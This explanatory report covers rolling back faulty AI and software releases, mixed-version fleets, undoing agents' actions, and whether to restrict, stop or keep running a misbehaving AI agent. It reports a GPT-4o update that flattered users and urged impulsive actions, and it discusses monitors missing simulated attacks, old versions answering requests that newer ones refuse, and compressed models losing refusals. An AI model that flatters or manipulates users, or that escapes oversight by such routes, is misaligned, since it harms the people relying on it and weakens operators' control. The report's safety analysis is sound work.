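Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a mild problem with a system prompt in April 2026. In preparation for Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, the company wrote an instruction telling the model to be less wordy. The instruction also reached users of the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In one later test, both Opus models scored 3 percent lower with it. Anthropic now tells its developers to apply a change meant for one model only to that model.

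Some effects of a faulty version remain after a developer has rolled back every part of the service. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), an overview for software engineers, points out that nobody can unsend an email or a payment, only send a correction. A deleted file can be restored only if someone kept a copy. If a developer has trained another model on the faulty version's outputs, that model keeps what it learned. Removing what it learned would take retraining or unlearning, and unlearning may only hide it.

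### Knight Capital

The best-documented failed reversal involved trading software, not AI. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of them.

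Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before a new trading program opened on August 1, Knight wrote code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. As a result, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on again.

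Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades involving more than 397 million shares.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders were still arriving with the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

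This reversal put the old code on all eight servers but left the reused flag in place. The result was much worse than the mixed fleet, because seven servers had worked before and now none did. Making every server in a mixed fleet run the same version therefore does not necessarily help. The older version may have been safe only with inputs and settings that have since changed.

Knight had installed the code in stages, but this apparently gave no warning because orders for the new program did not begin until August 1. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode, and that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning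 system from the market.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

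| Dates in April 2025 | What ChatGPT users could receive |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | The earlier or the updated model, as the update spread |
| Friday 25 to late Sunday 27 | The updated model |
| Late Sunday 27 to Monday 28 | The updated model with a corrected system prompt |
| Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 | Either model, while the rollback was under way |
| Afterward | The earlier model |

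The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that the rollback finished for free users before paying users. For part of that time, the version someone received could depend on whether they had a subscription. OpenAI did not report any harm from the mix of versions.

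Before release, the update's scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Because OpenAI restored the complete earlier version, it didn't have to work out which change was responsible, which is a strong reason to keep old versions intact. The rollback could not undo any impulsive decision a user had already made on the model's advice.

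### Anthropic's overlapping faults

A fleet can also become mixed without anyone releasing a new version. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers that summer. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different context window, affecting 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. The other two were a server misconfiguration and a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip.

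About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is much higher than the percentage of requests that were misrouted, because each user sends many requests. If a service misroutes 0.8 percent of requests independently at random, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted.

The effects also varied by platform. Less than 0.0004 percent of requests through Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, went to the wrong servers, and one Vertex AI customer reported on the forum Hacker News never having noticed a decline. Because three faults overlapped, users on different platforms reported different symptoms, which made a common cause harder to identify.

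Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the parts of the postmortem that Willison quotes. A test that scores only the final answer misses errors that the model corrects before giving it. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

The repairs also reached users at different times. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* (2025) lists a rollback for the compiler fault on Claude Opus 3 on September 12. The routing fix was complete on Vertex AI on September 16 and on Amazon's cloud service on September 18, a day after Anthropic published its account.

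Anthropic reversed three changes to Claude Code on April 7, 10 and 20, 2026. On April 10 it fixed a bug in a feature meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a session had been idle for more than an hour. The feature instead cleared it on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its choices. Some users therefore still had a model that was losing its earlier reasoning after Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7.

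Many of Anthropic's staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Mixed versions are especially awkward when the developer's staff and the public use different ones, because the people best able to diagnose a fault may not experience it. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build.

### Reversals that did not last

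At about 1:59 a.m. on July 25, 2026, a configuration update at OpenAI began causing errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the company's service for developers because it was incompatible with the version of an internal service that was already running. OpenAI reported that engineers rolled the update back by 2:50. But a separate bug kept the deployment system from blocking it, so an automated process installed it again. The errors returned at about 4:24 and lasted until 4:58, by which time engineers had repeated the rollback and applied the correct block.

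A smaller incident occurred during a repair on February 10 of that year. Paying ChatGPT users were seeing errors because one group of GPT-5.2 servers could not meet demand. While adding capacity, OpenAI briefly assigned some incompatible capacity and then removed it, which disrupted ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan.

Automated processes can roll back a system by accident, as happened in a major AWS outage in October 2025 (AWS, quoted in Willison, 2025). Two copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, AWS's database service. One copy ran unusually late and replaced the newest address plan with a much older one. The other copy then deleted the older plan because of its age, which removed all the service's addresses in the region.

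Ten days later, Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic, failed for eight and a half hours. According to paddo, two versions of its control system had processed customers' settings, and the result triggered a dormant bug. Microsoft had a staged release process and a saved copy of a working configuration, but no test that covered both versions together.

No public case shows an interrupted rollback of an AI model causing serious harm. The closest AI cases involve errors, outages and worse answers, and the largest documented loss comes from Knight's trading software. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such rollbacks are harmless, because a mixed fleet can produce a gray failure, which monitoring tends to miss, and companies choose which incidents to explain in public.

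### One conversation, two versions

Suppose a release stalls with 10 percent of servers still running the old version, and the service sends each turn of a conversation to a server at random. A ten-turn conversation stays entirely on the new version with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. It stays entirely on the old version with probability 0.1¹⁰, which is negligible. The probability that it meets both is:

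1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A tenth of the servers is therefore enough to affect about 65 percent of conversations. The share rises quickly with the number of turns, and agents may call a model hundreds of times during one task.

| Turns in the conversation | 1% of servers on the old version | 10% on the old version | 50% on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.8% |
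| 30 | 26% | 96% | Nearly 100% |

With fixed routing, often called sticky routing, the service chooses a version on the first turn and keeps it for the whole conversation. Ninety percent of conversations then use only the new version, and 10 percent use only the old one. Averaged across conversations, one turn in ten still uses the old version, but all of those turns now occur in a tenth of the conversations.

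Fixed routing removes the danger if it comes from switching between versions, for example because the two interpret a tool's output differently. But if one version is worse, fixed routing concentrates the damage on the users sent to it. Anthropic's routing in 2025 was sticky, so after a user's request reached the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too. Fixed routing can make such a fault easier to find, because engineers can compare complete conversations from each version.

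Routing also affects misuse. Suppose the old version answers a dangerous request that the new one refuses. Under random routing, someone who makes the request ten times has a 65 percent chance of reaching an old server at least once. Keeping each conversation on one version lowers the chance to 10 percent, but someone who makes the request in ten separate conversations still has a 65 percent chance. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep each account on one version, and even then some people could open more accounts.

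A conversation may use several models by design rather than because of a fault. OpenAI ran a router that chose a model for each request until it withdrew the feature from ChatGPT's free and $5 plans, The Decoder reported. The developer of such a router can therefore test the combinations in advance.

### Staged release, version pinning and tested reversal

Staged release gives a new version to a small share of machines or users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This deliberately creates a mixed-version fleet, but operators know how much of it has the new version and watch it. paddo reports that Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to reach all of them. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, releases to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 percent of users, with six hours at each stage. The payments company Stripe released changes to its payment software 5,978 times in a year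 and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases because they failed its checks.

Those schedules work when a fault appears quickly. OpenAI's sycophancy problem did not become clear until about three days after the release began, so Vercel's schedule, which would reach everyone after 24 hours, would not have contained it. Amazon's slower schedule might have, if OpenAI had been measuring the right thing. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised that any change that might make the model less intelligent would have a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which the company waits to see how the change performs before expanding it.

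Version pinning keeps a customer on a named version until the customer chooses to move. A hospital that has tested one model can keep using it while the developer updates or rolls back others. But a pinned customer may also stay on a faulty version after everyone else has left it.

Users can pin a model version only as long as the developer keeps that model in service. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that conversations begun on retired models continue on newer ones by default. GPTs, the customized chatbots that users build within ChatGPT, also move automatically to the closest current model. Anyone who tested such a chatbot with GPT-4o would need to test it again, and could not return to the old model if the new one performed worse.

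Operators can also test a rollback before they need it. A useful test covers the new version, the return to the old one and the mixture of the two in between, and it includes data that the new version has already changed. paddo gives the example of an update that deletes a database column. Switching the update off does not help if the old code needs that column. The usual precaution is to add the replacement first and keep both until a rollback is no longer likely.

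Such a test at Knight would have restored the old code while orders still carried the flag, and the runaway orders would have appeared in a simulation. The July incident at OpenAI suggests also checking that no automated process will reinstall the faulty version. OpenAI has since fixed the bug in its deployment system and is working on checks that compare each new configuration with the service versions that must support it.

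### Undoing what an agent has done

Rolling back an agent may require reversing its actions as well as its software. *Revisable by Design*, a 2026 paper on agents whose instructions change while they work, separates an agent's context from its effects on the world. The operator can always restore the context by deleting the most recent text, but whether they can undo the effects depends on what the agent did.

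Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

1. Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
2. The agent or person doing the restoring already has the authority to write that state back.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

They used these conditions to rate 536 tools that agents can call, and rated 333 as read-only. Their draft ratings classed 31 of the other 203 as exactly reversible and 18 as reversible apart from a limited difference that the owner accepts. The remaining 154 fell into the two most severe classes.

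Even these ratings may be optimistic. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and rated 67 more severely than the draft had and six less severely. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had called exactly reversible, but the review placed only two tools in that class. Some of the disagreement was about scope, such as whether an automatic notification counts as letting an outsider see the change.

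Restoring an earlier state can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy, which removed both edits. Merging the versions instead preserved the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, but overlapping edits had to wait for a decision. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added. The database then exactly matched its state before the agent started, so a check against that state would have passed.

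Their software can prompt for approval before an action that may be hard to reverse. On recordings of 1,209 harmless tasks, it would have done so 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per task. With thousands of agents, these prompts could create a backlog like the one from Waymo's confirmation requests.

### When an agent repeats itself

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action when its confirmation is lost. In the main experiment, agents built on two small Llama models carried out 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. Each trial paired a normal run with a matching run in which an action took effect but its confirmation never arrived.

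The agents completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs. In the trials where they had completed the normal run, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7 percent of the time. When the software simply retried failed calls, 53.3 percent of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. Commercial models showed a similar gap between their success on normal runs and their rate of recovery.

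Giving each action a unique key, like the refund numbers in the kettle example, lowered the duplicate rate only to 45.4 percent. The receiving service has to check the key, and just three of the 12 did. On those three, the agents recovered every time and caused no duplicates. A key therefore protects against duplicates only on services that check it, and the average over all 12 tasks hides this difference.

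Restoring an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, can cause duplicate actions even when a service checks keys to prevent them. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. Its software restores it to just before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. In their experiment, all ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. They tested only one model, with simulated services, but they also found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

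The keys that Sah and colleagues used avoid part of this problem because software calculates them from the task and the details of the call. A restored agent would get the same key if it requested exactly the same payment. But a language model can word a request differently each time, so the restored agent might get a different key.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. An employee could then restore the agent to the moment before the deletion, when the approval was still unused, and use it to delete another customer's data. Zheng and colleagues found that this worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed every time when the server kept a list of used approvals. They propose software that compares a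 restored agent's requests with a log of its earlier actions, but have not yet built it. *Resume Means Resume*, a 2026 paper on saving and restarting automated work, mentions an existing system called Crab that gives a restored agent the saved responses to actions it has already completed, so that it does not repeat them.

### Treating a task as one transaction

Several research systems are designed to make an agent's whole task atomic. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes that a task take effect only if it meets all its conditions, and that the system otherwise roll back or compensate for whatever the agent has done. Compensation means taking a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as refunding a charge. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails.

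A rollback can itself fail partway. Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel, but cannot get a rental car. The system tries to cancel the bookings in reverse order. It cancels the hotel, but the airline's website is down, so the customer has a flight and nowhere to stay. Sah and colleagues list faults during compensation, the process of undoing completed steps, as a separate category, but their experiments did not cover these faults.

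*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its working environment together, so that the agent's beliefs still match its files. It also keeps a memory of the failed attempt to let the agent try something else. The method helps only with what the system can restore, which does not include a sent email.

*Cordon* (2026) instead delays irreversible actions until it can check the task as a whole. Its developers tested it on 45 risky tasks that used several tools, and on five planned rollbacks. The median rollback took about four milliseconds, and the agents passed all 15 checks of whether they could resume correctly afterward. Delaying an action is probably the most dependable way to keep it reversible, but it does not work when the agent needs the action's result to continue, such as when it has to email a supplier for a price.

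## When a partial restriction is safer than a full stop

Some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible, so an operator who suspects a problem may have to respond before knowing how serious it is. The operator can restrict the system, stop it, or leave it running while investigating. Restriction is sometimes the best choice, but it can also be worse than either alternative, even though it looks like a cautious compromise.

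### The argument that partial disabling can raise risk

The argument has four premises:

1. A partly disabled system keeps acting.
2. Its capability and its safeguards need not fall together.
3. Tests of the intact system no longer describe it.
4. Its operator may not notice the difference.

The conclusion is that the altered system can be more dangerous than the intact one, or than no system at all.

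A partially disabled system becomes dangerous when its safeguards weaken more than the abilities they restrain, as in the compressed Llama model that Kadadekar tested. Outdated tests and inattentive operators would let the danger last, since anyone who knew that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests would probably withdraw it. The claim that such a system can be more dangerous than no system also depends on the unstated assumption that switching it off does little harm. Because the claim is only about what can happen, most restrictions could still be safe.

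### Objections

A weaker system can do less. An agent with a tenth of its former quota, for example, has fewer chances to make mistakes. A system that refuses less often can also seem more dangerous than it is, since Abbas and colleagues found that some of the replies that no longer refuse still do not help with the request.

A model's loss of capability protects better against misuse than against accidents. Designing a weapon takes expertise, so a model that has lost expertise is less useful to a criminal, but it can still delete the wrong folder, which takes almost no expertise.

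Large networks can often lose parts with little visible effect, but this depends on which parts they lose. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), researchers disabled 2 percent of the units in two open models. Both models' conversation stayed largely coherent when the units were chosen at random, but when the researchers targeted units linked to a particular language disorder, one model offered little more than minimal agreement. Operators do not choose what to unlearn or prune at random, so a model's tolerance of random damage is a poor guide to how it will respond to those changes.

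The most practical objection is that an operator can retest the altered system. Retesting does solve the problem of outdated tests, provided that she has time for it and tests the exact version her users will get. Testing a similar version is not enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared two copies of Qwen2.5-7B compressed to the same precision by different methods. Their scores on a set of math problems differed by only 0.6 percentage points, but one copy was right and the other wrong on 17.7 percent of the problems.

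Rare failures are harder to test for. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in every 1,000 actions, and a restriction raises this to three. In 1,000 tests of each version, the operator would expect one error without the restriction and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She would need roughly 8,000 tests of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that critical control systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, which testing alone cannot establish. Engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works.

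Operators usually notice an outage, but they may miss a serious decline that they expect to catch, because a deteriorating model still answers on time and in the expected format (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*). In one of Shelby's examples, a lender starts serving a new group of customers, and its credit model scores every application promptly but gets more and more of them wrong, while every measure of availability looks normal. Shelby considers this kind of gray failure the normal case for AI. That may be an overstatement, but a company that monitors only uptime cannot tell whether its own model is failing this way.

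The objection that limits the argument most is that the experiments mainly used open models with one to nine billion parameters. Results from somewhat larger ones are mixed:

- Xu and colleagues compressed the working memory of Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, to three bits, and only 1.2 percent of its refusals turned into compliance.
- At four bits, Mixtral 8x7B lost 10.6 percent of its refusals. It also began refusing about as many requests that it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate did not change. At two bits, it lost 93 percent.
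- *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) reports that one compression method reduced the test scores of Gemma 3 27B by around 20 percent. This was a loss of capability, and the researchers attribute it to a poor match between the method and the model.

Size therefore does not guarantee stability, but none of these models is close in size to the largest commercial ones. The public evidence on those comes mostly from incidents such as Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code. These incidents support the claims that behavior can change unexpectedly and that operators can miss the change, but they do not show that safeguards degrade faster than capability. Researchers have measured that effect mainly in small models.

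### Language models and the five conditions

Engineers can rely on a degraded mode when the system has separable parts and the engineers know what each part does, can detect a loss of function in time, and have tested the mode's limits. The system must also be able to reach a safe state. How well a language model meets these conditions depends largely on whether the operator changes the model itself or only what it can access.

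Parts of a model are not cleanly separable because different tasks share many components. Training a model to stop refusing requests on one subject, for example, can weaken its refusals on others. Tools are easier to separate, since removing web search does not change the model's weights. The agent may still behave differently without the tool, for instance by looking for a workaround.

Parts outside the model are also much easier to understand. An engineer can read a payment tool's code and list what the tool can do. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand AI components this well. They recommend placing little trust in these components and surrounding them with simpler guards, some of which are conventional software that engineers can verify.

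Some AI systems allow degradation to be detected in time. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking that, when the camera image is poor, enters a planned degraded mode and concentrates on the pedestrians who matter most for braking. Its monitors check the incoming image because the output doesn't show when a pedestrian has been missed. A second sensor can confirm a detection, but nothing prompts it to check for a person the camera has missed. A language model that has lost some of its refusals presents a similar problem because its harmful answers read like any others, and its input gives no warning either. An operator who restricted the model on purpose at least knows when to start checking for harmful answers.

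A degraded mode also needs its own limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against treating it as normal operation with lower performance. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives an example of explicit limits for software that manages computing infrastructure and checks its decisions in a simulation. If the simulation is unavailable, the software may take only actions that do not increase power use, move workloads or reroute data. An operator can write similar rules for an agent's tools, such as allowing it to read records but not change them, but not for a compressed model's judgment, because nobody can list the requests the model will now handle differently.

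A chatbot can stop safely after finishing its sentence, at least if no user urgently needs more help, but an agent may have to complete a transaction first.

Withdrawing tools or permissions can therefore meet all five conditions if the operator tests the result. Changing the weights generally fails at least the first two, and new tests only partly make up for that.

### When a 90 percent cut increases harm

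A large restriction can backfire. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to book and change appointments. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and one in 1,000 is a serious error, such as canceling the wrong patient's scan. Staff and monitoring software catch 90 percent of these errors before they do harm.

After a security scare, the group caps the agent at 1,000 actions a day and moves it to an older model. The older model makes serious errors three times as often. The monitoring software also misses more of them, because engineers tuned it to the newer model's mistakes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of mismatch between safeguards and the model in use among its hazards for AI developers.

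Harm here is the volume of actions, times the rate of bad ones, times the share that nobody detects:

H = V × r × u

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day (V) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 actions (r) | 1 | 3 |
| Serious errors a day | 10 | 3 |
| Share undetected (u) | 10% | 60% |
| Errors detected a day | 9 | 1.2 |
| Errors undetected a day | 1 | 1.8 |

The restriction multiplies harm by 0.1 × 3 × 6 = 1.8, but staff catch about one error a day instead of nine. A manager who watches that number would think the restriction had nearly solved the problem.

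The break-even point is where the three multipliers have a product of 1. With a 90 percent cut in volume, the increases in the error rate and the undetected share must together multiply harm by less than ten. If the hospital group could change only one of the figures, it would need one of the following to get back to the original level of harm:

- a cap of about 556 actions a day, a cut of 94.4 percent
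- an error rate of no more than 1.67 per 1,000
- an undetected share of no more than 33.3 percent

The share of errors that go undetected can grow at most tenfold, from 10 percent to 100 percent. So if the error rate had not changed, a 90 percent cut could not have increased the number of undetected errors, even with no detection at all. At a hospital that caught only half of its errors to begin with, the undetected share could only double. Worse detection is therefore most dangerous in systems that people previously monitored well.

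The formula assumes that every undetected error does the same amount of harm, but some restrictions reduce the harm per error instead of the number of errors. If the agent could still reschedule scans but no longer cancel them, and this halved the average harm per error, total harm would be 0.9 times the original.

An operator can count an agent's actions, but no public study has measured the other two figures for the same working agent before and after a restriction. The closest evidence on error rates is Anthropic's comparison of destructive actions by an older and a newer Claude model in tests designed to provoke them. For detection, Anthropic measured how many simulated attacks its monitor missed, but not how that number would change if a different model carried out the attacks. The tripled error rate and the rise from 10 to 60 percent are therefore illustrations rather than estimates.

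### What a full stop costs

Stopping the agent would eliminate its errors, but 10,000 bookings a day would go unhandled unless someone else took them over.

In some settings, doing nothing is a failure. *White paper* (2026), on adapting civilian research for defense software, notes that classical safety engineering favors halting under conditions engineers have not validated, but that a military system that halts may fail its mission. An abrupt stop can also cause the damage it was supposed to prevent. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, gives the example of a chemical plant, where cutting the power can release heat and pressure that the running process controls. American workplace law therefore requires that even a court-ordered halt leave time for a safe and orderly shutdown.

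Stopping an AI system does not repair the damage it has done or the systems that depended on it. Perez describes a scenario in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover, and the population has no other supply.

A stop can also be delayed because it is expensive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off but find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Suppose that stopping the hospital's agent costs $109,000 a day, and that a fault does $10,000 of harm on the first day and doubles daily. A manager who waits until the day's harm would exceed the cost of stopping will act on the fifth day, after $150,000 of damage. If a good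 fallback, such as a trained booking desk, reduced that cost to $15,000 a day, she would act on the second day, after $10,000 of damage.

Even a mandatory stop may not happen. Perez cites a finding from aviation that only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. He also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the classification mostly pointed to a lack of legal authority or technical means, so the 80 percent figure is not evidence that the downsides of stopping deterred people.

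### Fallbacks on paper

Whether operators can safely stop an AI system depends on what can take over its work. In a paper on financial companies in Britain, Shelby divides AI components into three classes. A component is substitutable if the company could adopt another model in reasonable time, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced or non-AI form, and irreducible if it has no workable fallback. The most dangerous combination is an irreducible component in a critical service.

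A component can change class without anyone deciding that it should. One of Shelby's examples is a chatbot that answers customers' questions at a company with a fully staffed call center. The chatbot is degradable because the staff can take over. As the chatbot proves reliable, the company is tempted to cut staff, and eventually those who remain can't handle the calls, but the continuity plan still lists them as the fallback. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". He calls such fallbacks fictional and recommends regular exercises to expose them, since people also lose skills they no longer practice.

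Switching to another AI company can fail too. Ticong (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that confirmed incidents at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for more than an hour on September 3, while Gemini users also complained of problems. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, the three companies fixed their faults within two to three hours. Disruptions are also becoming more common. According to a count summarized in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, four major AI apps had a combined six days in the first quarter of 2025 when reports of trouble exceeded ten times a service's usual level, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Companies that use AI therefore need a working fallback even if nobody orders a stop for safety reasons.

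Governments could require any AI provider whose model does high-stakes work to have a tested plan for moving that work to a weaker but more trustworthy model, or to a system without AI, much as they require hospitals to have backup power. If the provider learned that its main model was dangerous, it would warn its customers, send their requests to the substitute with adapted instructions, and add human supervision until it had fixed the problem. Regulators could then order the main model shut down without cutting off everyone who relied on it.

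Choosing the substitute is the difficult part. An older model may share flaws with its successor and be less cautious, and it needs enough computing capacity to take over all the work at once. Gabrielson's objection to rarely used fallbacks also applies here, and his remedy would mean sending the substitute some ordinary work every day.

Anthropic already uses an older model as a fallback on a small scale. When a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). This does not show whether Opus 4.8 could take over all of Fable 5's work at short notice.

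With the same model, a partial restriction became a full stop. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from it and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) apologized for the disruption and said that its other models were not affected. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the technique that prompted the order more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. An operator can impose only the restrictions her system can enforce, so she needs to build those controls beforehand.

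Lawmakers have begun to consider the risks of shutting down AI systems. Perez notes that California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take into account whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, lists measures that range from suspending one pattern of use to shutting a system down. Neither proposal sets an order for applying its measures.

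### Choosing between the three

We can extend the hospital case to compare all three choices. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 daily bookings are urgent and cost $100 each if nobody makes them, while the others cost $1 each. Stopping the system for a day then costs $109,000. Restricting it to urgent bookings costs $9,000 a day, plus the harm from any remaining errors. The table shows the daily total for different costs per undetected error.

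| Cost of one undetected error | Leave alone | Restrict, with error rate and detection unchanged | Restrict, with both worse as above | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $9,500 | $18,000 | $109,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $14,000 | $99,000 | $109,000 |
| $2 million | $2 million | $209,000 | $3.6 million | $109,000 |

A restriction without side effects is the best choice when an undetected error costs between $10,000 and $1 million. Below that range, the errors don't cost enough to justify the interruption. Above it, even the tenth of errors that remain under the restriction are too many. A restriction with side effects is always worse than leaving the agent alone, although it costs less than a full stop in the first two rows.

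The benefit also depends on which bookings the cap allows. If the cap had blocked 90 percent of bookings at random, its daily cost would have been a tenth of the cost of leaving the agent alone plus nine-tenths of the cost of stopping it. This weighted average cannot be lower than both costs, so a random cap cannot be better than both alternatives, even with no side effects. It may still give people time to investigate. A restriction is safer than a full stop mainly when it preserves the work people most need, or removes the actions most likely to do harm, without changing how the system does the rest.

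Before choosing, an operator should therefore establish:

1. How much harm the intact system is doing, and whether that harm is growing.
2. Which tasks cannot wait, and how long the fallback could handle them with the staff and computing capacity available today.
3. Whether the restriction changes the model or only its access, and whether anyone has tested the exact version that will remain in use.
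4. What share of bad actions people and monitors catch after the restriction. She can estimate this by planting harmless fake errors. In the hospital case, staff would have to catch more than 40 out of 60 for the restriction to do less harm than the intact agent, and by a clear margin, since 60 is a small sample.
5. Who has the authority to restrict the system, stop it and restore it.

Carlucci and colleagues modeled a typical AI company's controls using leading developers' published safety frameworks and other public documents. The modeled controls included a named role with the power to expand an AI model's use before an audit was complete, but no named role with the power to reduce it. Such a role may exist inside the companies, but outsiders cannot check.

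If the harm is severe or growing and the essential tasks have a working fallback, the operator should stop the system. If there is no adequate fallback, she can keep the system running only for those tasks and have a person approve each risky action. Limiting the system's permissions is preferable to altering the model. If the harm is small and the only available restriction is untested, she should usually leave the system unchanged while she tests the restriction on a copy.

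She also needs to decide in advance what would justify lifting a restriction. For machines that act in the physical world, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends requiring evidence that the original cause is gone, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that someone should reauthorize the system to operate. A week without reported errors would not be enough for the hospital, because its staff were already catching fewer errors while more patients were being harmed.
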